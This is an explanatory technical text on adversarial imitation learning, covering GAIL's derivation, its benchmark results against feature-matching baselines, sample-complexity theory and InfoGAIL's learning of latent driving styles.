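$$\sum_{s,a}\max_{0<D<1}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log D + \rho_\pi\log(1-D)\Big].$$

The adversary's objective measures how well a classifier separates the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's. The classifier gives each pair a probability $D$ of having come from the expert, and the objective increases when $D$ is high on the expert's pairs and low on the learner's. Training this classifier, called the discriminator, with the usual logarithmic loss therefore solves the adversary's problem. The reward is then $r = -\log(1-D)$.

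Setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero gives the best classifier and its reward:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}, \qquad r^*(s,a) = \log\left(1+\frac{\rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}\right).$$

The reward depends only on the ratio of the two occupancies. *On Discovering Algorithms For Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh and Paruchuri, 2025) therefore divides methods of this kind into two parts, one that estimates the ratio and one that turns it into a reward.

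A neural network classifier can detect differences between driving-speed distributions that a short feature list cannot. In the table below, the expert and learner both average 60 km/h, and their squared speeds both average 3,680, so an adversary limited to speed and squared speed cannot tell them apart. The table gives occupancies as shares of time because discounting multiplies both columns by the same constant.

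| Speed (km/h) | Expert | Learner | Best $D$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.34 |
| 70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 80 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

The learner receives an average reward of 0.61 per step and could raise it to 1.10 by keeping to 50 and 70. But if it gave up 60 altogether, the next classifier would reward it for returning to 60. When the learner's and expert's occupancies match, $D$ is one half everywhere and the reward is 0.69 at every speed.

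### The distance that GAIL minimises

With the best classifier in place, the score measures how far apart the two occupancies are. Let $m$ be their average, $(\rho_{\pi_E}+\rho_\pi)/2$. Substituting $D^*$ gives, up to a constant,

$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_{\pi_E}) = D_{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\|\,m) + D_{KL}(\rho_{\pi_E}\,\|\,m).$$

This is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence* without the usual factor of one half. It is the sum of two Kullback–Leibler divergences, each of which is an average log ratio between two distributions. It is zero only if the occupancies are equal, so a value of zero means that the learner behaves like the expert, which a feature distance of zero doesn't guarantee. When the occupancies are shares of time, the divergence can't exceed $2\log 2$, about 1.39. In the speed example it is 0.20.

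Ho and Ermon show that any strictly decreasing convex classifier loss yields a regulariser of this type and, with it, a different divergence. *f-GAIL* (2020) learns the divergence itself.

The derivation lets $D$ take any value at any pair, but in a continuous environment the learner almost never repeats a recorded pair exactly. A classifier with complete freedom could output 1 on the recorded pairs and 0 everywhere else, and the learner would earn nothing whatever it did. GAIL therefore depends on a property that is not in the formula, which is that a neural network of limited size, trained a little at a time, tends to give similar outputs for similar pairs. Without this property, a pair close to a recorded one would earn no more than a distant one.

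### The algorithm

GAIL starts with a randomly initialised policy network and discriminator network, and repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record the state-action pairs.
2. Take one gradient step on the discriminator, raising the average of $\log D$ on the expert's pairs plus the average of $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's.
3. Take one trust region step on the policy, using $-\log(1-D)$ from the updated discriminator as the reward, plus $\lambda$ times the policy's entropy.

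*Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) calls $-\log(1-D)$ the positive logarithmic reward, as opposed to $\log D$, which is never positive. The limit on the policy step comes from IM-TRPO.

In the second step, GAIL trains the learner against a partly fitted discriminator instead of using the closed formula for the best reward. The Jensen–Shannon divergence therefore describes the procedure's goal better than it describes any single step.

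### Nine control tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated tasks from OpenAI Gym, a standard collection of reinforcement learning environments. Three are small, classic problems: balancing a pole on a cart (Cartpole), swinging up a two-link pendulum (Acrobot) and driving an underpowered car out of a valley (Mountain Car). In Reacher, an arm with two joints moves its tip to a target. In the other five, a body learns to move forward. These range from the one-legged Hopper, with 11 observed numbers and 3 controls, to Humanoid, with 376 observed numbers and 17 controls.

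Ho and Ermon trained the expert policies by reinforcement learning on each task's true reward. This made scoring easy, but the expert and the learner also shared a body and a simulator, which is close to the most favourable setting for imitation.

The experiments compared GAIL with three other methods. Behavioural cloning trained on 70% of the recorded state-action pairs and used the rest to decide when to stop training. The other two methods ran the policy search of Ho and colleagues with hand-specified reward classes. Feature expectation matching (FEM) used Abbeel and Ng's class, and game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL) used Syed and Schapire's. All policies and GAIL's discriminator had the same architecture, with two hidden layers of 100 units. FEM, GTAL and GAIL had the same amount of interaction with the environment on each task. The table gives average returns for selected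 dataset sizes, counted in trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs.

| Task | Trajectories | Random | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 734 | 1,008 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| HalfCheetah | 25 | −282 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 | 4,463 |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,572 | 3,065 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 3,648 | 4,946 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
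| Walker | 25 | 1 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | −2,053 | −5,744 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Ant | 25 | −70 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 5,093 | 5,096 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Humanoid | 240 | 123 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 | 9,575 |

The gap between GAIL and the feature methods is widest on Ant, a four-legged body. With 25 trajectories, GAIL came within about 2% of the expert's performance, while both feature methods did far worse than a random policy. On Humanoid, the feature methods got about halfway from random to expert performance, and GAIL slightly exceeded the expert's average.

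More expert trajectories did little for the feature methods. On Humanoid, FEM went from 5,093 to 5,192 when the dataset tripled. On HalfCheetah, it scored 734 with 4 trajectories, −375 with 11, 344 with 18 and 502 with 25. More data should have helped if the problem were a poor estimate of the expert's feature averages, so the more likely causes are the reward class or a policy search that got stuck. A small feature distance at the end of training, alongside a poor return, would point to the reward class, but Ho and Ermon report only returns.

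A discriminator had much less room to improve results on the easier tasks. On Hopper with four trajectories, FEM already matched the expert, and GAIL scored only about 1% higher. On Cartpole, FEM, GTAL and GAIL all reached the maximum of 200 from a single demonstration. Ho and Ermon's own results include those ties and a few narrow losses for GAIL, although they write that it always beat the other methods on the three classic tasks. On Mountain Car with four trajectories, for example, FEM averaged −99.3 and GAIL −101.4, a difference well within the spread of either method's scores.

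Walker with four trajectories is another exception. GAIL averaged 4,878, no better than GTAL's 4,946, and its standard deviation was 2,848, against 66 for GTAL. The GAIL policy presumably walked well on some attempts and fell early on others. With 11 trajectories, GAIL scored 6,850 with a standard deviation of 39, ahead of GTAL's 6,139. These standard deviations measure variation across repeated attempts by one trained policy. Ho and Ermon averaged over seven separately trained policies only for the three classic tasks and Reacher, so the results for the five moving bodies provide little evidence of how much GAIL varies between training runs.

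Cloning did best on Reacher, where Ho and Ermon list no results for the feature methods. With four trajectories, cloning scored −11.0, while GAIL scored −67.2, which was worse than the random policy's −43.2. A small entropy bonus raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 11 trajectories the two were about level, and with 18 cloning was slightly ahead again, at −4.8 against −5.0 for the best version of GAIL. The expert scored −4.1.

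The blog post *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code* (2017) reports an independent run of the released code on Cartpole and Mountain Car. The results were comparable to the published ones, except that GAIL did worse on Cartpole with 7 and 10 trajectories, a difference the blogger hoped was noise. The post also notes that the code keeps the behavioral cloning policy that did best on the validation data, but uses the policy from the last iteration for the other methods.

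### Which features did the baselines have?

How strongly the Ant result favors learned rewards over hand-specified ones depends on the features that FEM and GTAL received, which Ho and Ermon do not name. The best evidence of what they were comes from Kim and Park (2018), who repeated the nine-task comparison in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, mostly with GAIL's own code and with the same settings. They state that all the algorithms used the raw state and action encodings as features. The original runs probably did too, but the exact list is unconfirmed and may also have included simple transformations such as squares.

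If the features were raw encodings, nobody had designed them for the task. The adversary could compare the average angle, velocity and torque of each joint, but not how these vary or combine. In running, each leg swings forward and back, but a leg held still at the midpoint of the swing has the same average angle. Large torques that alternate in direction average out to the same value as gentle ones, but could score very badly under a true reward that penalises effort. This might explain how a learner could match the expert's features on Ant and still do worse than random, though no published measurement confirms it.

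In earlier experiments, Ho and colleagues chose features to suit each problem, such as contact with targets or closeness to other cars, and the same policy search often imitated well. The nine-task comparison therefore shows that a neural network can imitate without hand-chosen features on problems where a generic feature list fails, but not that it would beat features chosen for the task.

Kim and Park's own method helps to separate the size of the reward class from the use of a trained discriminator. It is a version of feature matching called generative moment matching imitation learning (GMMIL), and it replaces the list of features with a *kernel*, a fixed formula for how similar two state-action pairs are. The reward for a pair is, up to scale,

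$$r(s,a) \;\propto\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} k\big((s_j^E,a_j^E),(s,a)\big) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k\big((s_i,a_i),(s,a)\big),$$

its average similarity to the expert's $M$ recorded pairs minus its average similarity to the learner's $N$. With the Gaussian kernel they used, similarity falls off with squared distance, and matching is equivalent to matching infinitely many features at once. Like the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the resulting distance is zero only if the occupancies are equal. The adversary still calculates its best reward by formula, as in 2004, and has no network to train.

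GMMIL matched or outperformed GAIL on the nine tasks, by up to 41% when demonstrations were scarce. It used a generic measure of similarity and a much richer class of rewards than the feature methods, and this was enough, at least for bodies whose state is a list of joint readings. So the feature methods' poor results on the harder tasks do not show that a reward needs a neural network. Kim and Park warn that similarity measures of this kind lose power as the number of inputs grows and might do so with images.

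Kim and Park also found that GAIL performed much worse on Reacher, Walker and Ant when it had few demonstrations, and they suggested two causes. The first is an imbalance in the discriminator's training data. Four trajectories supply 200 expert pairs, while the learner supplies 50,000 in every iteration. GAIL's code gives the expert pairs more weight to compensate, but Kim and Park suspect this is not enough. The second is that the Jensen–Shannon divergence becomes nearly flat when expert and learner hardly overlap. A policy slightly closer to the expert then scores almost the same, so the gradient provides little guidance for improving it.

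### Few demonstrations, much practice

On the four locomotion tasks other than Humanoid, GAIL almost always achieved at least 70% of the expert's performance, even with only four expert trajectories. It trained for 25 million environment steps on each of these tasks, which is 125,000 steps per recorded state-action pair when it had four trajectories. On Humanoid it trained for 75 million steps, and the smallest dataset contained about 4,000 pairs. It trained for 10 million steps on Reacher and 1.5 million on each of the classic control tasks.

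FEM and GTAL used as much practice in the environment as GAIL, so practice does not explain GAIL's lead over them. It does matter in the comparison with cloning, which used none. On Ant with 11 trajectories, 25 million steps of practice raised the score by about 8%, from 3,066 for cloning to 3,307 for GAIL. On Humanoid with 80 trajectories, practice raised it from 1,397 to 10,201.

Ho and Ermon acknowledge that GAIL is not particularly efficient in how much environment interaction it needs. Estimating its gradient took about as many environment steps as reinforcement learning had needed to train the experts on the true reward. Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn considerably faster if it started from a cloned policy rather than a random one.

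They also name two ways to need less practice, each of which requires something GAIL does not. Guided cost learning, another 2016 method that alternates between fitting a cost and improving a policy, fits simple models of how the environment responds, but works well only where those models are accurate. DAgger can query the expert for which action to take, whereas GAIL has to find, by random exploration, actions that bring its occupancy closer to the expert's.

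## How many demonstrations a larger reward class needs

GAIL's discriminator can express far more rewards than a short list of features can. The learner must estimate the expert's average score under each of these rewards from the demonstrations alone. If the reward class is large and the demonstrations are few, some reward in the class will probably score the demonstrations very differently from the expert's usual behaviour, and the learner may then imitate patterns that appear in the demonstrations only by chance. Theorists have worked out how many demonstrations are needed to rule this out with high probability, and the number depends on the size of the reward class.

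### From 10 features to 1,000

Abbeel and Ng proved a bound of this kind for weighted sums of $k$ features. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the learner falls short of the expert by at most $\epsilon$ if the number of recorded trajectories $N$ satisfies

$$N \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The recordings are used to estimate $k$ averages. The error of each estimate shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so halving $\epsilon$ takes four times as many. The factor $k$ arises because the total error is measured as a Euclidean distance. If each of the $k$ estimates is off by $e$, that distance is $e\sqrt{k}$, so keeping it fixed as $k$ grows requires the number of recordings to grow in proportion to $k$. The logarithm comes from requiring all the estimates to be accurate at once.

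With $\gamma = 0.9$, returns can reach 10. Keeping the shortfall to at most 1 with 95% confidence then requires about 12,000 trajectories for ten features and about 2.1 million for 1,000. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of demonstrations grows in proportion to the number of features. These are worst-case figures, but Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used one two-minute drive per style.

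The factor of 100 also depends on how the proof limits the weights. With Syed and Schapire's weights, which add up to 1, an error in the reward cannot exceed the largest error in a single feature, so $k$ appears only inside the logarithm. For the same tolerance, and ignoring approximation errors, their bound rises from about 10,800 trajectories to 19,100, a factor of 1.8. They believed that the same analysis covers Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, where the absolute values of the true reward's weights also sum to at most 1. A long list of features therefore raises the number of demonstrations needed mainly if many of the features can carry substantial weight together.

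### Measuring the size of any reward class

A neural network has no list of features to count. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, extended the analysis to general reward classes. Their distance between two policies is the adversary's largest gap, with the long-run average reward per step, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$, in place of the discounted return:

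$$d_{\mathcal R}(\pi,\pi') = \sup_{r \in \mathcal R}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[r]\big).$$

The class must contain $-r$ whenever it contains $r$. Statisticians call a distance of this form an *integral probability metric*. If $\mathcal R$ consists of all *1-Lipschitz* rewards, those that change by at most one unit when the state-action pair moves by one unit, the result is the *Wasserstein distance*, the least total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other. In the speed example, with the expert at a steady 60 km/h and the learner split between 40 and 80, the distance is 20 km/h, which equals the gap between their expected rewards under $-|v-60|$.

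The number of demonstrations needed depends on the size of the reward class, measured by its *covering number* $C_{\mathcal R}$. This is the smallest number of rewards such that every reward in the class is within a small tolerance of one of them at every state-action pair. For example, if each reward is a weight between −1 and 1 times a single feature between 0 and 1, ten evenly spaced weights cover the class to within 0.1. Each additional feature multiplies the number of weight combinations, so the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly in proportion to the number of features.

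Chen and colleagues compare the learner's distance from the true expert with the smallest distance any available policy could achieve. Leaving out constants, the optimisation error and a term for the confidence level, the excess is at most about

$$B\sqrt{\frac{\log C_{\mathcal R}}{NT/\zeta}},$$

where $B$ is the largest reward and $NT$ is the number of recorded pairs, from $N$ trajectories of $T$ steps. The factor $\zeta$ corrects for the similarity of neighbouring pairs, since two recordings of a car a tenth of a second apart contain little more information than one.

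For $q$ fixed features, the logarithm is roughly $q$. For a network with $D$ layers of width $d$, it is roughly $d^2D$, which is about the number of weights. With the other constants set to 1, the remaining logarithms ignored and a target error of 0.1, ten features need 1,000 effectively independent pairs and 1,000 features need 100,000. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units, like GAIL's discriminator, needs about 3 million.

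The guarantee covers only the rewards in the class, and a small class may leave out what the expert cares about. A larger class covers more of the expert's possible aims, but the same demonstrations then give a looser guarantee. The class of all 1-Lipschitz rewards is an extreme case. Its rewards can vary almost independently across the cells of a fine grid, so the logarithm of its covering number grows with the number of cells. For Hopper, dividing the range of each of the 14 observation and action dimensions into ten intervals gives $10^{14}$ cells.

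Chen and colleagues also compared a fully trained reward network with one whose first two layers stayed at their random starting values, which makes its reward a weighted sum of 512 fixed random features. On Acrobot, Mountain Car and Hopper, the fully trained network did slightly better, but its training was less stable and took longer to converge. Each task had 500 expert trajectories, so the experiment shows little about how either reward performs when demonstrations are scarce.

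### When one trajectory is enough

GAIL often came close to the expert's performance with about 200 recorded pairs. For a network the size of its discriminator, the rough formula above gives an error bound of 12 with that many pairs. But the average rewards of two policies in Chen and colleagues' normalised class can differ by no more than 2.8, so the bound, though true, is uninformative here.

In *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) studied TV-AIL, whose adversary may choose any reward between −1 and 1 for every state, action and time step. This is the largest reward class possible within those limits. On Hopper, with one expert trajectory of 1,000 steps, TV-AIL still scored only 33 points below the expert, while behavioural cloning scored 2,543 below. With ten trajectories, the gaps were 7 and 1,397 points.

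The usual proof shows that the learner's shortfall is at most twice the error in the estimated expert occupancies, then bounds that error in terms of the amount of data. Xu and colleagues built a small problem in which this bound is far too loose. It has 19 good states and one bad state. The expert's action earns one point and leads to another good state, while any other action earns nothing and leads to the bad state for the rest of the task. A single trajectory shows only one of the 19 good states at each step, so the estimated occupancies are off by 1.89 per step, or 1,895 over 1,000 steps. The resulting bound on the shortfall is 3,789, although a learner can lose at most 1,000. TV-AIL lost 0.71, and lost the same amount when the task was twice as long.

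A two-step version of the problem shows how the learner finds the right action in a state missing from the recordings. Two good states, A and B, are equally likely at the start, and the expert's action leads to either with equal probability. Both recorded trajectories start in A, and then one stays in A and the other moves to B, so the data don't show what the expert does in B at the first step. A cloned policy guesses there and is wrong half the time, which loses an average of 0.5 points out of 2.

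Let $\beta$ be the probability that TV-AIL takes the expert's action in B at the first step, and assume it copies the recorded actions elsewhere. The mismatch at the first step is 1 for every $\beta$, because the recordings contain no visits to B. A wrong action in B leads to the bad state, which the expert never visits, so the mismatch at the second step is $1-\beta$. The total is $2-\beta$, which is smallest at $\beta = 1$, so TV-AIL recovers the expert's action in B from the second-step data.

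Xu and colleagues prove that this works at every step except the last, which no later step can correct. The expected shortfall is therefore at most a constant, regardless of the task's length or number of states. The proof assumes a finite problem with known dynamics, and another theorem extends it to approximate solutions. FEM, GTAL and GAIL did about as well as TV-AIL on such problems, so the result does not depend on how a method limits its rewards.

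In the 20-state test, cloning lost 999 of the 1,000 points, but that comparison is harsh on cloning because the policy learned a separate rule for each time step. With one rule for all steps, it would have had about 50 examples of each good state from the same trajectory. The Hopper results are better evidence for the advantage of adversarial imitation.

In other problems, the pessimistic bound is accurate. Suppose an action affects only the immediate reward, not the next state. Two starting states are equally likely, and of ten one-step recordings, four start in the first state and six in the second. A learner that takes the wrong action in the first state a fifth of the time matches these frequencies as closely as the expert's own policy does, but loses 0.1 points. Cloning would copy the expert perfectly here. When Xu and colleagues extended such problems over many steps, the total error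 grew in proportion to the task's length.

Locomotion tasks in which a fall ends the episode resemble the favourable case. This resemblance cannot explain all of GAIL's success, because GAIL matched the expert with four trajectories on HalfCheetah, where episodes do not end when the body tips over. GAIL may also succeed because a discriminator trained by small gradient steps reaches only a few of the rewards its network could represent, while the covering number counts all of them.

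### Counting practice as well

More recent theory no longer assumes that the learner knows the environment. It involves two quantities, the number of expert trajectories $N$ and the number of practice episodes $K$. If an episode's total reward lies between 0 and 1, a tolerance of $\epsilon = 0.01$ is 1% of the maximum.

*Provably and Practically Efficient Adversarial Imitation Learning with General Function Approximation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced OPT-AIL, which applies online optimisation to the reward. Its theory covers general function classes, whereas most earlier theory required finite or linear problems. The number of demonstrations it needs grows with $\log C_{\mathcal R}/\epsilon^2$, where $C_{\mathcal R}$ measures the size of the reward class and $\epsilon$ is the target error. The number of environment interactions it needs also grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, and depends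 on the size of the reward class, the size of the class of functions that predict future return, and how hard the environment is to explore.

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, separated the two costs more clearly. Their method, MB-AIL, fits a model of how the environment responds to actions and plans in it. Up to logarithmic factors, it needs

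$$N \approx \frac{\sigma_E^2\,\log C_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon^2} + \frac{\log C_{\mathcal R}}{\epsilon}$$

demonstrations, where $\sigma_E^2$ is the variance of the expert's return. Bounds that depend on this variance are called *second-order*. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, an expert whose return has a standard deviation of 0.5 requires $2{,}600 \log C_{\mathcal R}$ trajectories, and one with a standard deviation of 0.05 requires $125 \log C_{\mathcal R}$. Because $\sigma_E^2$ is the largest variance under any reward in the class, enlarging the class can raise both factors in the first term.

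The size of the class of environment models affects only $K$. If the reward class contains only one reward, the learner needs no demonstrations. Li and colleagues proved that any algorithm needs at least about $\sigma_E^2/\epsilon^2$ demonstrations on a family of problems constructed for the proof. The number MB-AIL needs is therefore within a factor of $\log C_{\mathcal R}$ of the best possible.

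The number of demonstrations behavioural cloning needs grows with the size of its policy class rather than the size of a reward class. Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial imitation needs fewer demonstrations when the possible rewards are highly structured, and that cloning has the advantage when the expert follows a simple, deterministic rule in a random environment. For example, a driver who always brakes at the same distance is easy to clone in any traffic, but an adversarial learner has to match how often the driver reaches each situation, and random traffic makes those frequencies harder to estimate.

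Li and colleagues tested a neural network version of MB-AIL with three random seeds. On Humanoid, it scored 5,816, compared with 5,885 for the expert, 2,014 for OPT-AIL, 1,614 for GAIL and 343 for behavioral cloning. On Hopper and Walker, MB-AIL and OPT-AIL scored nearly the same.

### Faster rates for a regularised objective

For a tolerance $\epsilon$ of 0.01, a requirement proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$ is 10,000 times some constant, while one proportional to $1/\epsilon$ is 100 times some constant. In *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) reached the $1/\epsilon$ rate for both demonstrations and practice by regularising the reward and the policy together. Their objective subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared reward, averaged over the expert's and the learner's behaviour. It also penalises a policy for departing from a reference policy. If the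 reference chooses actions uniformly at random, this second penalty is equivalent to the entropy bonus in GAIL.

A single state-action pair shows why the squared penalty helps. Let $x$ be the expert's occupancy minus the learner's, and suppose the estimate of $x$ from the recordings is off by $e$. If the reward is only required to lie between −1 and 1, the adversary picks −1 or 1 according to the sign of $x$. An error can flip that sign and lower the objective by up to $2e$. With the penalty, the adversary maximises $xr - \alpha r^2/2$, so the best reward is $x/\alpha$. The error shifts its choice by $e/\alpha$, which lowers the objective by only $e^2/(2\alpha)$. For 100 recordings, $e$ is about 0.1, so with $\alpha = 1$ the two losses are up to 0.2 and 0.005. Since $e$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, its square shrinks as $1/N$. The penalty on the policy has a similar effect on planning errors,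 and the combined bound is of order $1/K + 1/N$.

Zhou and colleagues compare this guarantee with earlier ones in a table, part of which appears below. The rates are worst-case and leave out the factors for task length and class size. $K$ is the number of whole episodes, so the number of practice steps is $K$ times the length of the task.

| Method | Expert | What falls below $\epsilon$ | $N$ | $K$ |
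|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-loss cloning | Deterministic | Difference in return | $1/\epsilon$ | 0 |
| Log-loss cloning | Any | Difference in return | $1/\epsilon^2$ | 0 |
| OPT-AIL | Any | Difference in return | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| MB-AIL | Any | Difference in return | $1/\epsilon^2$ | $1/\epsilon^2$ |
| Dually Regularized AIL (Zhou and colleagues) | Any | Regularised gap | $1/\epsilon$ | $1/\epsilon$ |

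The third column matters most for the last row because the regularised gap includes the penalties, so a learner can make it small while its return is still noticeably below the expert's. Weakening the penalties brings the two measures closer but raises the constants. With the reward penalty split equally between expert and learner, reducing $\alpha$ from 1 to 0.01 multiplies the demonstrations required by about 45. The practice requirement contains a term proportional to $1/(\tau\epsilon)$, where $\tau$ is the strength of the policy penalty. If $\tau$ must shrink in proportion to $\epsilon$, that term scales as $1/\epsilon^2$ again. Zhou and colleagues state that their rates do not directly apply to the plain difference in return.

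For that plain difference, and for a deterministic expert, cloning already achieves the $1/\epsilon$ rate without any practice. Foster and colleagues showed that with the logarithmic loss, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $R$ is the largest possible total reward and $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, which must include the expert's. If the expert acts at random, the worst-case rate is $1/\sqrt N$, and they proved that no method can improve on it in general, even by querying the expert during training.

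According to these results, an adversarial method needs fewer demonstrations than cloning mainly when its reward class is much smaller than the policy class that cloning would have to search. A reward class built from a short list of features can be that small. GAIL's discriminator had the same hidden layers as its policy, so the size of its reward class does not explain why it needed so few demonstrations.

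## InfoGAIL: imitating several driving styles from pixels

The algorithms and bounds so far treat all the demonstrations as the work of one expert. Recordings of people rarely fit this assumption because some drivers overtake on the left and others on the right, and one driver may do both on different days. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) extends GAIL to such recordings. It assumes that a hidden variable $c$ selects one of several expert policies before each drive. The number of values $c$ can take and the probability of each are known, but the value for any given drive is not recorded.

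GAIL matches the average of the experts' occupancies. Among policies that act only on the current state, only one that blends the experts' behavior can do this. In a state where half the experts steer left and half steer right, it picks a side at random, then picks again at the next step. The driving policies in InfoGAIL could not make even this random choice without help, because they draw each steering angle from a bell curve of fixed width around one preferred value. If that value is halfway between left and right, the car steers toward the vehicle it should be passing.

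### A code for the driving style

InfoGAIL gives the policy $c$ as an extra input, written $\pi(a \mid s, c)$. The training procedure draws a value, called the *latent code*, at the start of each drive and keeps it fixed until the end. The extra input does nothing by itself, because a policy that ignores it can satisfy the discriminator equally well. Li, Song and Ermon therefore reward the policy for behaviour that reveals its code. They measure this by the *mutual information* between the code and the trajectory $\tau$:

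$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) - H(c \mid \tau).$$

$H(c)$ is the uncertainty about the code before seeing the drive, and $H(c \mid \tau)$ is the uncertainty after seeing it. With two equally likely codes, $H(c)$ is $\log 2$, or 0.69. The mutual information is 0.69 if the code can always be identified from the drive, and zero if the code has no effect on how the policy drives.

Computing this requires $P(c \mid \tau)$, the true probability of each code given the drive, which is unknown. A third neural network, $Q$, estimates it. The mutual information then splits into three parts:

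$$I(c;\tau) = H(c) + \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \tau)\,\|\,Q(\cdot \mid \tau)\big)\big].$$

The last part is never negative, so dropping it leaves a lower bound that an algorithm can compute:

$$L_I(\pi,Q) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log Q(c \mid \tau)\big] + H(c) \;\le\; I(c;\tau).$$

If $Q$ gives the correct code a probability of 0.9 on every drive, the bound is 0.59. Training $Q$ to predict the code tightens the bound, and training the policy to make the code predictable raises it. The full objective is GAIL's with this bound as an extra term:

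$$\min_{\pi,Q}\,\max_D\; \sum_{s,a}\Big[\rho_{\pi_E}\log D + \rho_\pi\log(1-D)\Big] - \lambda_2 H(\pi) - \lambda_1 L_I(\pi,Q).$$

The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the importance of the code and of randomness in the policy. Because whole sequences of images would take too much computation, $Q$ receives one state-action pair at a time. Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a code for each drive and run the policy with that code.
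2. Update the discriminator to separate the expert's pairs from the learner's.
3. Update $Q$ to predict the code from the learner's pairs.
4. Take a trust region step on the policy, with $-\log(1-D(s,a)) + \lambda_1 \log Q(c \mid s,a)$ as the reward, plus the entropy bonus.

The training targets for $Q$ are the codes that the procedure drew itself, so nobody has to label the demonstrations. The codes can still match human styles, because the discriminator rewards behaviour found in the recordings while $Q$ rewards behaviour that differs between codes. Splitting the recordings into their natural groups earns both rewards. However, the objective does not specify which difference the code should capture. If drivers varied in both speed and the side on which they passed, a two-valued code could capture either.

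### Learned features and borrowed ones

The driving experiments used TORCS, an open-source racing simulator, with demonstrations from a human driver. A network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs converts each colour image of 110 by 200 pixels into 1,024 grids of 7 by 13 values. The policy learns from these grids rather than from the raw pixels.

The discriminator receives a smaller image, 50 by 50 pixels, and learns its own visual features through three convolutional layers. $Q$ has the same design. The reward was therefore learned without anyone listing lane position or distance to other cars, which every designer in the feature-matching experiments had to do. All three networks also receive ten further numbers, which give the car's velocity, its previous two actions and a damage reading. The damage reading gives the discriminator direct evidence of a collision, even if its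 visual features miss it.

A person also specified the number of styles and their relative frequency, and added a hand-written term to the reward. Adding such a term is called *reward augmentation*. Li, Song and Ermon argue that even when nobody can write a complete reward for driving, people can fairly easily list a few things the car should or should not do.

InfoGAIL also changes how GAIL trains. The policy starts from behavioural cloning, as Ho and Ermon had suggested. The discriminator also trains on older drives from a replay buffer. It outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability, with its weights clipped to between −0.01 and 0.01, so that it approximates the Wasserstein distance.

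### Circles, turns and overtaking

In the simplest test, a policy steers a point moving across a plane at constant speed, based on the point's last five positions. The unlabelled demonstrations contain three kinds of circular path. Cloning drifted off the circles. GAIL produced circles but did not separate the three kinds, while InfoGAIL reproduced each kind under its own code. All three policies had the same architecture, including the input for the code, so the mutual information term probably explains why InfoGAIL separated the kinds and GAIL did not. The results are shown only as a plot of the paths, without a numerical score.

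The driving tests were *turn*, where the driver takes a bend in the inner or outer lane, and *pass*, where the driver overtakes another car on the left or right. Each test used 80 demonstrations of 100 frames, a code with two values, and a constant reward for every step the car kept going. Early in training, the cars often crashed and the code made no visible difference. By the end, the two code values produced clearly separate paths, with a few exceptions. On *turn*, a value halfway between the two, which never occurred in training, produced a path between the lanes.

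Since $Q$ learns to recognise codes from the learner's drives, it can also sort the human recordings by code. The table gives the share of expert state-action pairs from *pass* that each method assigned to the correct side.

| Method | Uses labels? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | No | 50.0% |
| K-means clustering | No | 55.4% |
| Principal component analysis | No | 61.7% |
| InfoGAIL | No | 81.9% |
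| Support vector machine | Yes | 85.8% |
| Convolutional network | Yes | 90.8% |

InfoGAIL's accuracy was more than three quarters of the way from chance to that of the best supervised classifier, and on *turn* it sorted nearly every pair correctly. Each frame was scored separately, and a frame from well behind the other car may hold little evidence of which side the driver will choose. That would explain why even the supervised network reached only 90.8%. Both tasks had exactly two styles, and the designers set that number in the algorithm.

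### Why GAIL swerved

On *pass*, the car trained with ordinary GAIL overtook on the right and then swung suddenly to the left, which no expert had done. Li, Song and Ermon attribute this to the discriminator, which classifies state-action pairs, so a whole drive need not resemble any whole demonstration.

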